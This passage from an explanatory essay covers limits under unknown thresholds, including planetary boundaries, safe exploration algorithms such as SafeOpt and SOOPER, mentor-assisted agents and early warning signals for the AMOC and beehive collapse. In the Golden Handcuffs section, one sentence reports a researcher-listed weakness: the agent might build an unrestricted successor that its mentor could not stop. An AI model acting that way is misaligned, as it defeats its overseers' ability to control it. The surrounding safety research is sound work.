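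People who disagree about values may still agree on a limit. Margolis and Nævdal cite work by Michael Farmer and Alan Randall showing that citizens with different moral positions often include safe minimum standards in their agreements. A limit can also help rivals coordinate. The capability thresholds that AI companies set for their models are limits of this kind.

Enforcement can make a fixed limit sensible for the regulated party even where the natural risk does not rise abruptly at any point. Under the US Clean Air Act, local authorities risk losing control over economic development policy if average pollution exceeds a federal limit. Because this danger starts abruptly at the limit, an optimiser in their position would stop there.

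A fixed limit has these advantages only if people can measure the control variable. They can measure carbon dioxide, but Montoya and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably estimate the measures of genetic and functional diversity proposed for biodiversity. A firm commitment is also stricter than necessary if good evidence later shows that the threshold lies much further away. The people who set the limit can reduce this problem by stating beforehand what evidence would justify moving the limit and who will judge that evidence.

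### When the boundary is already behind

Under the procedure, people who have already passed a planetary boundary should return within it. PIK calls for bringing the planet back within all nine boundaries. The marginal rule often gives a different answer, because retreating from a level already reached safely gives up benefits without adding safety.

That argument does not hold for ice sheets, where a crossing would not be immediately visible. Carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm in 1987, but the absence of a collapse since then is weak evidence that the threshold lies higher. Returning to 350 ppm is worthwhile if it prevents a temporary excess from tipping the system, or reduces the loss from a crossing that has already happened. It also reduces the damage from warming that does not depend on a threshold.

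The ozone layer is the main example of returning within a boundary after crossing it. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, the world crossed the ozone boundary in the late 1980s and came back within it after countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. In 2009, however, Rockström and colleagues had written that the world appeared to be on a path that avoided crossing the boundary. Either way, countries acted on a pollutant they could replace, and the ozone layer could recover, unlike a melted ice sheet.

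The boundary does not determine how fast to return once it is crossed, or what to sacrifice on the way. In the fishing example, a manager with a stock of 0.15 can get back to 0.2 by closing the fishery for about four months, but this would break the promise of a minimum catch. Seven planetary boundaries have been crossed, so policymakers must also choose which to address first. The zones of increasing and high risk give a rough order of urgency, but setting priorities requires estimating how much each measure would reduce the expected loss and how much it would cost, and the fixed limit was meant to avoid the need for those estimates.

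## Advancing only where the next step can be shown safe

In safe exploration, the planner takes only certified steps, which existing measurements show to be safe with a stated confidence. The limit moves with the evidence, so the planner can go further if measurements made along the way show that the threshold is much further off, which a fixed limit would not allow.

These methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, chooses actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its choices to earn more. Most algorithms with proven performance assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. This assumption fails when a mistake is irreversible, such as crashing a helicopter.

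### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel require that the agent will probably be able to return. Like the viability kernel in the fishing example, this requirement excludes states that are harmless in themselves but leave no way out.

The safety requirement applies to whole plans because the same move can be part of a safe plan or an unsafe one. If a move has a 1 in 20 chance of stranding the agent, an agent that makes it twice has a 90 percent chance of being able to return, but only an 86 percent chance if it makes the move three times.

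Planning with the average of the possible maps does not ensure safety. Suppose a path home either always works or never works, with even odds. On the average map the path works half the time, so repeated attempts seem almost certain to get the agent home. But if the first attempt fails, all the others will too.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe plan exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It plans on the average map but subtracts a penalty wherever the result of a move is uncertain. Every plan that meets this condition is safe, but some safe plans don't meet it. In one small test, the method overestimated the chance of getting stuck by a factor of two.

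They also simulated a rover on the terrain of a real 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars. The rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could enter a crater and never get out. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
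| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, and the one that planned using the average map did equally badly. No plan guaranteed that a rover could return. Caution increased what the rover learned up to a point, after which more caution reduced it.

### How SafeOpt certifies a step

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, consider a doctor who is looking for the best pattern of electrical stimulation for a patient with an injured spinal cord. Some patterns help and others hurt, and similar patterns tend to have similar effects. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, searches for the best setting while trying to avoid any setting that falls below a safety limit. The distance above that limit is the safety margin. The algorithm works as follows:

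1. Start with at least one setting known to be safe.
2. Measure the margin there. The measurement may contain some error.
3. Calculate a confidence band, a range that should contain the true margin at each setting. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain further from the settings already measured.
4. Take the bottom of the band at a safe setting and subtract the most that the margin could lose on the way to another setting. If the result is not negative, add the other setting to the safe set.
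5. Choose the next measurement from within the safe set. SafeOpt picks the most uncertain setting among those that might enlarge the set or turn out to be the best. Then return to step 3.

Step 4 requires a bound, L, on how much the margin can change per unit change in the setting. If the bottom of the band is m at a given setting, every setting within m/L of it is safe.

Suppose a planner at level 50 measures a margin of 10, give or take 2, and knows that the margin can fall by at most 0.5 per unit. The true margin is at least 8, so it cannot reach zero within the next 8/0.5 = 16 units. The planner can go to level 66 and measure again. The table continues the example, assuming that the margin actually falls by 0.2 per unit, reaching zero at level 100, and that each measurement is centred on the true value.

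| Level | Measured margin | Bottom of the band | Certified step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 ± 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 66 | 6.8 ± 2 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 75.6 | 4.9 ± 2 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 81.4 | 3.7 ± 2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 84.8 | 3.0 ± 2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The steps shrink as the planner approaches level 90, where the margin is no larger than the measurement error. The planner never goes past 90 and so gives up the last ten safe units. If repeated measurements reduced the error to 1, the planner could approach 95.

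The guarantee fails if the margin drops suddenly. Suppose the margin follows the same path to level 60, where it is 8, then falls to zero within one unit and keeps falling. The measurement at 50 still certifies everything up to 66, so a planner who takes the full step crosses the threshold. Stopping at 60 to measure again would not help, because a margin of 8, give or take 2, certifies another 12 units. To be safe from this drop, the planner would have needed a slope bound of 8 per unit, which cuts the first certified step from 16 units to 1, and if the margin can jump, no step can be certified at all.

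### The theorem and its assumptions

Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt is safe if four assumptions hold. The starting settings must be safe. The planner must know bounds on the unknown function's slope and on its norm, which measures how complicated the function is. The measurement noise must be limited in size and average to zero.

With probability at least 1 − p, where p is the tolerated chance of error, every setting that SafeOpt tries is safe, and after a finite number of measurements it finds one almost as good as the best it could safely reach. An even better setting may lie beyond an unsafe gap, where SafeOpt will never find it.

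The tolerated error p covers the whole run, so the risk does not add up from step to step as it does in the 0-to-100 case. But p accounts only for misleading measurements, not for the chance that an assumption is false, which may be much larger.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data, including muscle responses to spinal stimulation in injured rats. An ordinary search algorithm soon chose stimulation patterns below the safety limit, while SafeOpt explored a large share of the patterns it could reach safely and rarely chose one below the limit. In a test on film ratings, both algorithms began with a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's first four suggestions all scored above the limit, but the ordinary algorithm's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, did not.

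In practice, many versions of SafeOpt lack the guarantee. The theorem often requires a band so wide that it prevents any exploration, so programmers replace it with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations on either side of the prediction. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, ran SafeOpt with this narrower band 10,000 times on an artificial problem. SafeOpt broke the safety limit in 2,862 runs, even though it had a correct slope bound.

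Their alternative, LoSBO, needs only a slope bound and a limit on measurement error to be safe, as in the 16-unit example. The slope bound is still hard to obtain. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating it from data requires measurements, which must themselves be safe. It is also hard to tell how steep a cliff is from measurements taken on its safe side.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

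The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists applications of safe methods to flying robots, walking robots and car steering. Most of these applications set the width of the band by rule of thumb, which often invalidates the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. The review suggests simulation as one way to estimate the slope bound. Simulation makes sense for a robot that engineers can model well, but much less sense for a threshold that nobody has observed.

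Newer algorithms change the assumptions but do not remove them. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) replaces the slope bound with a bound on the function's norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety at each round, again assuming a safe start. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes both a safe start and a known slope bound.

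Other researchers have combined measured margins with a guaranteed way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* does this for a rover that moves between a limited number of places, and *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) does it for machines whose motion is continuous.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a cautious policy already known to be safe as a fallback. Before each action, their program SOOPER adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the safety budget, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the cautious policy. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, for example, it would allow an action with an estimated further cost of 5 but not one with 7.

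Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three obstacles made of tyres. After training, SOOPER earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy, and it stayed within the safety budget throughout.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) generate many possible models of how a car moves and allow only policies that are safe in all of them. With enough models, at least one is likely to be close to the truth, which guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − 2p. The car improved on its starting policy while staying within the safety limit. A version that relied on the average prediction had more serious collisions.

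Both experiments used neural networks to predict the car's behaviour. The proofs require error bands that reliably contain the truth, and neither team proved that its networks' error bands do.

The guarantees also suit a race car better than a catastrophe that can happen only once. They limit the average penalty per run, so if a crash carries a penalty of 100 and the limit is 1, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred is acceptable. Both methods assume that someone returns the car to the start after each run, and both teams leave learning without such resets to future work.

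### Why a learner needs prior knowledge

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions it knows nothing about. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent can find out which is which only by trying one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result in it.

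Researchers get around the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, has enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, or can get help. SafeOpt depends on prior knowledge. It begins at a setting known to be safe and uses the slope bound to work out what one measurement implies about the next setting.

In the 0-to-100 case, the planner knows that staying put is safe but has no measurements of the levels ahead, so no algorithm can lower the 1 percent risk of advancing the first unit.

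### Assuming the worst

One response is to judge every plan pessimistically. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter design an agent that considers many models of the world and gives each plan the value it would have in the worst plausible one. Suppose a plan gains 10 in every model except one, where it loses 100, and the agent gives that model a 1 percent probability. The plan gains 8.9 on average, but the agent values it at −100 and rejects it as long as it still considers that model plausible.

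The agent can also hand control to a mentor, such as a human operator. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also prove that it avoids causing any event of a chosen degree of complexity that has never happened before, with a probability that the designer can make as high as desired. The designer does not have to define which events are bad. The paper does not give a practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

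### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often an agent needs to ask for help. The action at each step has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these chances. An agent that is almost always right can still be very dangerous, because a 99.9 percent chance at each step leaves only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand steps.

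The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own:

R = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T) − (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_T),

where m and a are the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each of T steps under the mentor's action and the agent's. The agent can apply advice from one situation to another because of an assumption called local generalization. Using the mentor's action from a similar situation reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations. This is like SafeOpt's slope bound, except that the agent does not need to know L.

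With this assumption, an agent must still, in the worst case, keep asking for help at a steady rate or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless. It then asks for help occasionally to learn the mentor's policy, and also whenever a situation is too unlike those on which it already has advice. As the number of steps grows, both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help fall towards zero.

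The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn a high reward, in an environment with permanent consequences and no resets. Regret is now the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the bound grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Since the exponent is below 1, the average shortfall per step goes to zero, but it may do so very slowly. To halve the bound on the average shortfall, the agent needs 16 times as many steps if n is 1, and about 4 million times as many if n is 10.

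The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it is only as good as the mentor's judgement. A surgeon can advise a surgical robot from experience, but nobody has experience beyond the highest level yet reached. A mentor who wrongly thinks the next step is safe will lead the agent across the threshold, and the agent's regret relative to the mentor will still be zero.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

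Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent cautious by including in its prior the possibility of a reward as low as −L, where L is a large number, even though its actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue as long as it keeps doing familiar things. It therefore expects to gain little from an unfamiliar plan, which might bring a reward as low as −L.

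A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. The best possible value is 1, so if the agent sees a chance q of receiving −L forever, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. If L is 999, a 0.2 percent chance is enough to bring in the mentor.

The agent also occasionally hands control to a randomly chosen mentor, to learn strategies it would not try by itself. The probability of starting a handover at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes close to or beats its best mentor on all but a shrinking share of steps. The number of exceptions in T steps grows slightly faster than T^(2/3).

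The safety theorem covers any event that a computer program can recognise. If the shortest such program is K bits long, and L is at least 2^(K + C) for some constant C, the agent acting on its own never causes the event before a mentor has. Each additional bit doubles the required L, so protection against complicated events requires an extremely large imagined loss. A larger L also makes the agent call in a mentor at smaller risks.

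Ebtekar and Cohen list several weaknesses in their agent. No computer can run it exactly, so any real version would be an approximation. The agent also avoids new things even when they are harmless, which may prevent it from doing anything far beyond its mentors' abilities. It might even build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

The theorem's protection can also lapse when the threshold is unknown. Suppose the event is the level reaching a new record. Once the mentors have safely set many records, the theorem no longer rules out the agent setting the next one, because the required L rises with the number of times the event has happened. But in the 0-to-100 case, each safe record makes the next step more dangerous. The agent is protected only if some other simple description singles out the dangerous step.

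### Tolerating an error or pricing it

In safe exploration, the planner sets a tolerated chance of error and works out how far they can go. The marginal rule has no such limit, but counts the loss from a crossing against advancing. Without measurements of the margin, the tolerated chance of error only determines a percentile of the prior, like the fixed boundary at level 5 in the 0-to-100 case.

The planner still has to consider the loss to choose a sensible tolerance for error. Suppose measurements show that a 16-unit step is safe, with a 5 percent chance of error. Each unit is worth 1, and a crossing causes a loss of D and forfeits the gain from the step. If every error led to a crossing, the step would be worthwhile only if 0.95 × 16 exceeded 0.05 × D, so D would have to be below 304. If D were 10,000, the chance of error would have to be below about 0.16 percent.

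If the band and the slope bound are certain to be correct, certified steps carry no risk, so both approaches accept any that bring a gain. They may disagree when the next step cannot be certified. In the earlier example, the planner at level 90 has a measured margin of 2, give or take 2. Suppose the planner has also learned that the margin falls by 0.2 per unit, considers every value in the band equally likely and cannot measure again. The threshold is then equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 20 units, and the next unit has a 5 percent chance of crossing it. Under the marginal rule, the planner should continue to 100 if the loss is 10, but stop at 90 if it is 20 or more.

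Economists can therefore use certification to reduce the hazard rate in their calculations. Certification is most valuable when the loss is very large or hard to estimate, because a truly safe step is worth taking however large the loss would have been.

### Which thresholds have a measurable margin

To certify a step as safe, a planner needs a quantity that shows the remaining distance to the threshold, a limit on how fast that quantity can change, and results that arrive before the next step. A precise measurement of the current level is not enough. For example, scientists know the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air very accurately, but that measurement does not show how much more can be added before the climate tips.

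| Threshold | Possible measure of the margin | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating of a chemical reactor | Degrees below the known limit | Heating may suddenly accelerate |
| Hospitals running out of beds | Free beds | New infections fill beds only later |
| Seawater entering an aquifer | Saltiness of test wells near the coast | Seawater may take a path between the wells |
| Collapse of a fish stock | None from counting fish alone | Nobody knows how few fish are too few |
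| Collapse of the AMOC | Strength of the current | The critical strength is unknown, and the record is short |
| Loss of an ice sheet | Rate of melting | The ice responds long after a crossing |
| Exhaustion of a deposit of unknown size | None without a survey | Extraction reveals only that some was left |

Engineered systems are the best candidates for this rule, because engineers often know the limit and can test parts of the system separately. AI developers can measure what a model does, but certifying a step as safe would also require dangerous capabilities to change smoothly enough for a slope bound to hold.

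Even when harm arrives after a delay, a planner can certify a step as safe if they can bound the harm still to come. Suppose a city has 100 free hospital beds, give or take 10, and past infections will fill at most 60 of them. The city then has a margin of at least 30 beds. If new infections can fill at most 10 beds a day, it can safely wait three days before tightening restrictions, provided the restrictions work at once on new infections. The Greenland ice sheet might have no such margin, because past warming may already have taken it across its threshold.

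## Reading warning signals and measuring their errors

Many systems behave differently near a threshold, so a planner may be able to tell that the threshold is getting closer even when, as with the AMOC, no measurement shows how far away it is. A warning signal is a measurement whose distribution changes as the threshold nears. It can produce a false alarm, which is a warning when no crossing is near, or a miss, which is the absence of a warning when a crossing is near.

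### Critical slowing down

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Scientists call this critical slowing down. The pull towards the system's resting state weakens, as it does for a ball in a bowl that becomes shallower. After a nudge, the ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom, and once the bowl is flat it doesn't come back at all. Weather and other small disturbances affect a lake or an ocean all the time. As recovery slows, the effects of each disturbance last longer and overlap with those of the next, so the fluctuations grow and each measurement resembles the last one more closely.

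Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, derive the usual indicator from this behaviour. Let y be the system's distance from its resting state and a its recovery rate. Without new shocks, y shrinks at the rate ay, so a share e^(−aΔ) of it remains after a time Δ. With small random shocks, measurements taken Δ apart follow

next y = e^(−aΔ) × current y + new shocks.

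The new shocks are independent of the current value, so only the factor e^(−aΔ) links one measurement to the next. As long as the variance is steady, the correlation between successive values is e^(−aΔ), which rises towards 1 as a falls to 0. The variance is s²/(2a), where s is the strength of the shocks, so it also rises as a falls. The table compares two recovery rates for monthly measurements.

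| Recovery rate, per month | Time to recover halfway | Correlation between successive months | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 months | 0.61 | 1 (baseline) |
| 0.05 | 14 months | 0.95 | 10 times the baseline |

An observer can reverse the calculation and estimate the recovery rate from the correlation, but this requires a long record. A formula in Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, implies that a variance estimate from 50 years of monthly data has a standard error of about 8 percent at the faster recovery rate and 26 percent at the slower one. The error is larger because slower recovery leaves fewer independent observations, even though it also strengthens the signal.

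In principle, the recovery rate, a, can also be used to estimate when the system will reach the threshold. Most work on warning signals assumes a fold, a tipping point at which the resting state meets a point of no return and both disappear. Close to a fold, a² is proportional to the remaining distance, so if the pressure on the system rises steadily, a² falls linearly to zero at the threshold.

Suppose the recovery rate, a, was 0.5 in 1950 and 0.4 in 2000. Then a² fell from 0.25 to 0.16, and at that pace it reaches zero in 2089. If the true rate in 2000 was 0.45, the date is 2213, and if it was 0.35, the date is 2048. The date also depends on the type of tipping point. At a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to oscillations, a itself falls in a straight line, and with the original figures it reaches zero in 2200.

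### When the signal is missing or misleading

Du Plessis and colleagues list four assumptions behind the use of critical slowing down:

1. The system moves slowly through a tipping point at which a stable resting state loses its stability.
2. The random shocks are simple, typically unrelated to one another, and small.
3. The data are plentiful, accurate and frequent enough to estimate the recovery rate.
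4. The system is close enough to the tipping point for the standard formulas to hold, and the pressure on it changes slowly and with a consistent trend.

Researchers do not always state these assumptions, and it is often unclear how to check them.

A large shock, or a chance run of small ones, can tip a system whose recovery from disturbances has not slowed, so there is no warning signal to detect. For example, a sudden jump in fishing can push a healthy fish stock below the size it needs to recover. Near a threshold, chance collapses also limit how long the signal stays useful. In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's model of the AMOC, an observer who looks at 50 years of data at a time can detect the rising variance from about 60 years before the threshold. In the last 20 years or so before the threshold, the average wait for a chance collapse is shorter than that 50-year window.

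Fast change can also tip a system without warning. If the pressure rises faster than the system can adjust, the system may fall so far behind its resting state that it never returns, even though that state is still stable. This appears to have happened in the simulations where the AMOC collapsed only when carbon dioxide rose quickly. A system may also pass a threshold briefly without harm if the pressure reverses soon enough. A forecaster who faces fast change therefore needs to know the future pressure as well as the past trend.

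*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) collects further exceptions from ecological models. In one model of a food chain, slightly more variable conditions wipe out the top predator, but the variance of the populations does not change beforehand. In another, the variance of a prey population falls as predation nears the level that destroys it. In a model of grazing, by contrast, variance and correlation both rise although the prey decline smoothly and there is no threshold. In a model of young fish, adults and predators, the signal appears only in the young fish, and only if the shocks hit them alone.

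### Measuring false alarms and misses

Even if all four assumptions hold, variance and correlation can drift upwards by chance, so a forecaster has to decide how strong a trend must be to count as a warning. A lower bar catches more approaching collapses but causes more false alarms.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured this trade-off on three records, from a simulated population under growing stress (40 measurements), water fleas driven towards extinction in a laboratory tank (16), and an Antarctic ice core covering a past glaciation (121). They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold. They then simulated 500 new records from each model and checked how well a rising variance distinguished the two groups. They also tried a model comparison, which measures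 how much better the fold model explains a record than the stable model does.

| Record | Signal | False alarms when it detects 90% of approaching collapses | Detections when it allows 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | Rising variance | 49% | 25% |
| Simulated population | Model comparison | 55% | 61% |
| Water fleas | Rising variance | 81% | 5% |
| Water fleas | Model comparison | 35% | 34% |
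| Ice core | Rising variance | 93% | 5% |
| Ice core | Model comparison | 0% | 100% |

Rising variance did no better than guessing on the ice-core record. A forecaster who wanted to catch 90 percent of the approaching collapses would also have raised false alarms for 93 percent of the stable systems. These are best-case figures, because the simulated records satisfied the assumptions behind both signals. The model comparison scored perfectly partly because the records came from the two models it compares.

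A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between detections and false alarms. The horizontal axis is the share of stable systems that set off the alarm, and the vertical axis is the share of approaching collapses that do. Each possible trigger level for the alarm gives one point on the curve. An alarm that never sounds is at the bottom left, and one that always sounds is at the top right. Guessing gives the straight diagonal between them, and a good signal bends the curve towards the top left corner, where there are no errors.

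In the simulated population, rising variance detects 25 percent of collapses at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and 90 percent at a rate of 49 percent. The model comparison detects 61 percent of collapses at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and 90 percent at a rate of 55 percent. The model comparison is therefore much better for someone who can tolerate few false alarms, while variance is slightly better for someone who must catch 90 percent of collapses. How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm they do compared with missed collapses.

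People often summarise the curve by the area under it. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen system on its way to collapse gives a stronger signal than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The area alone does not show crossings like this one. The same kind of curve can describe any alarm, including a capability evaluation of an AI model.

### Testing only on systems that collapsed

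Researchers often test warning signals on historical collapses, such as abrupt climate shifts in the distant past. Such a test can show how often a warning appeared before a collapse, but not how often it appeared without one following. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that selecting cases because they collapsed can also create spurious warnings. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that a matching defendant is innocent.

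In one study, researchers simulated 1,000 populations that die out if they fall below a certain size, and kept all conditions constant so that no threshold was approaching. By chance, 266 of them collapsed. In many of these, variance and the correlation between successive values rose more strongly before the collapse than was usual among all the simulated populations. This happened because a population can reach the point of no return by chance only through a quick run of losses. Successive values in such a run are similar to each other and far from the average, which looks like critical slowing down.

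These warnings do not count as successes, even though the populations did collapse. Until the last moment, each population was far more likely to recover than to die out, and another population with the same record might well have survived. The model comparison found no false trends in the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings do not consider it immune to the fallacy.

Experiments avoid the problem because researchers choose the systems before anyone knows what will happen to them. In an experiment described by Boettiger and colleagues, Stephen Carpenter's team added a predatory fish to one lake to push its food web towards a sudden shift, and left a neighbouring lake alone as a control. The adult fish eat the competitors of their own young, which can produce a fold. The team found warning signals in the altered lake. This is strong evidence that critical slowing down can occur in a whole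 ecosystem, where conditions are much harder to control than in a laboratory. But one altered lake and one control are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### Ten beehives

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compares more cases. In 2018, sensors recorded the temperature inside ten hives in northern Italy every 20 minutes. Five colonies had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and collapsed. The other five were treated and survived. The table gives the area under the detection curve for three signals.

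| Signal | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising correlation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and correlation often rose in the collapsing colonies, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. In the daily data, the trend in variance was usually stronger in the survivors. The best signal was a falling temperature, but it was only modestly better than guessing. With ten hives, all these figures are very uncertain.

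Lack of data is part of the explanation. When Proverbio and colleagues simulated a declining colony, one year of measurements gave no lasting, statistically significant signal, however often they sampled. In a simulated record of 10,000 days, the signal took about 1,600 days to appear, but mites can destroy a colony within one or two years. The temperature fluctuations in the real hives were also strongly related to one another, contrary to the second assumption. In the colony models, the population shrinks smoothly to zero instead of jumping, which may be why the average was more useful than the fluctuations.

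Proverbio and colleagues also chose the average-temperature cutoff that best separated the two groups, and counted an alarm when a hive first stayed above it for five days. In the daily data, three of the five collapsing hives and all five survivors triggered the alarm. In the 20-minute data, all ten did, with a median date of 20 September for the collapsing hives and 23 September for the survivors. They suggest that even an imperfect alarm could help a beekeeper if it comes some weeks before the collapse.

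### Why a forecast needs a deadline

Whether the alarms in the healthy hives were false depends on what they predicted. Every colony eventually dies, so a forecast that a colony will collapse can never be wrong. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore argue that a forecast must cover a fixed period, such as the next 20 years. After that period, an observer can classify the forecast as a detection, a false alarm, a miss or a correct all-clear. Neither the error rates nor the curve can be calculated without these classifications.

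In the earlier example, a² was 0.16 in 2000 and fell by 0.0018 a year. If that linear trend continues, a² will be 0.07 in 2050 and below zero in 2100, so the forecast is that the system will tip within 100 years but not within 50. A forecaster who worries more about misses can warn whenever the projected value is below 0.08 instead of below zero. The 50-year forecast then becomes a warning as well, but there are more false alarms overall.

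A shorter period also makes it more plausible that the past trend will continue. For a system such as the AMOC, however, nobody can score enough real forecasts to learn the error rates, because there is only one AMOC. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend testing on large sets of simulations, some of which tip and some of which do not, though the resulting error rates are only as realistic as the simulations.

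### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

In 2023, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen predicted that the AMOC would collapse around the middle of this century. Continuous direct measurements began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures in the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. They subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. In the resulting series, variance and correlation rose above their normal range around 1970. To estimate a date, they assumed that the AMOC was approaching a fold and that the pressure on it had grown at a constant rate since 1924. Their best estimate was 2057 until they found a coding error, and the correction they published in 2025 moved it to 2065.

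Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested this method on 10,000 simulated records from a system that cannot tip. The method gave a collapse date every time. Extrapolating the correlation gave one in about three quarters of cases, and a method that allows for changes in the random shocks gave one in about half. All three methods assume that a tipping point exists and estimate only its date.

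Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, then fitted the AMOC series with a slightly more flexible model that allows a tipping point but does not require one. It fitted at least as well as the original, and in the best fit the AMOC weakens smoothly and never tips. When they applied the 2023 method to records simulated from this model, it still gave tipping dates clustered around mid-century.

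| Analysis of the sea-surface record | 95% range for the collapse |
|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, preprint | 2034–2128 |
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, as first published | 2025–2095 |
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected | 2037–2109 |
| The same, subtracting the global average once instead of twice | 2075–2288 |
| Morr and colleagues, same model with a prior | 2055–2512 |
| Morr and colleagues, same model without a penalty on one parameter | 2042–5108 |

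The choice between subtracting the global average once or twice matters a great deal. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted it twice because that best matched more direct measurements of the current. Morr and colleagues could not reproduce that match, and found that the Pacific at similar latitudes has warmed at about the global rate, which favours subtracting the average once. They also found that the original series included areas covered by sea ice and weighted areas incorrectly. After they fixed both problems, the rise in variance and correlation was no longer statistically significant.

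Morr and colleagues add that a 95 percent range of this kind describes how often the method would capture the true date over many repetitions, not the chance that a collapse will fall within it. To get a probability that a planner could use in the marginal rule, an analyst needs a prior over possible dates and the model's other unknowns. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that their range holds only if their model is approximately right. That condition is the weak point, because a model without a collapse fits the data equally well.

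The critics accept that the AMOC may already have lost stability, and some other evidence suggests that it has. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports critical slowing down in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic, both in observations and in climate models. The models match the observed signal only at warming levels above the Paris Agreement goal, which suggests that they overestimate the AMOC's stability. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* uses bivalve shells to identify a recent loss of stability in the region, but also an earlier one, after which the AMOC did not collapse.

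Other researchers look for physical signs instead of statistical ones. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse and found that the fresh water carried by the AMOC across the southern edge of the Atlantic reached a minimum beforehand. Observation-based estimates suggest that the real AMOC is heading the same way. The usual statistical signals were less dependable in the simulation because they changed with the stretch of the record analysed. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) used a more detailed ocean simulation, in which the Gulf Stream shifted 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward trend in the same place since 1993, which is indirect evidence that the AMOC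 is weakening now.

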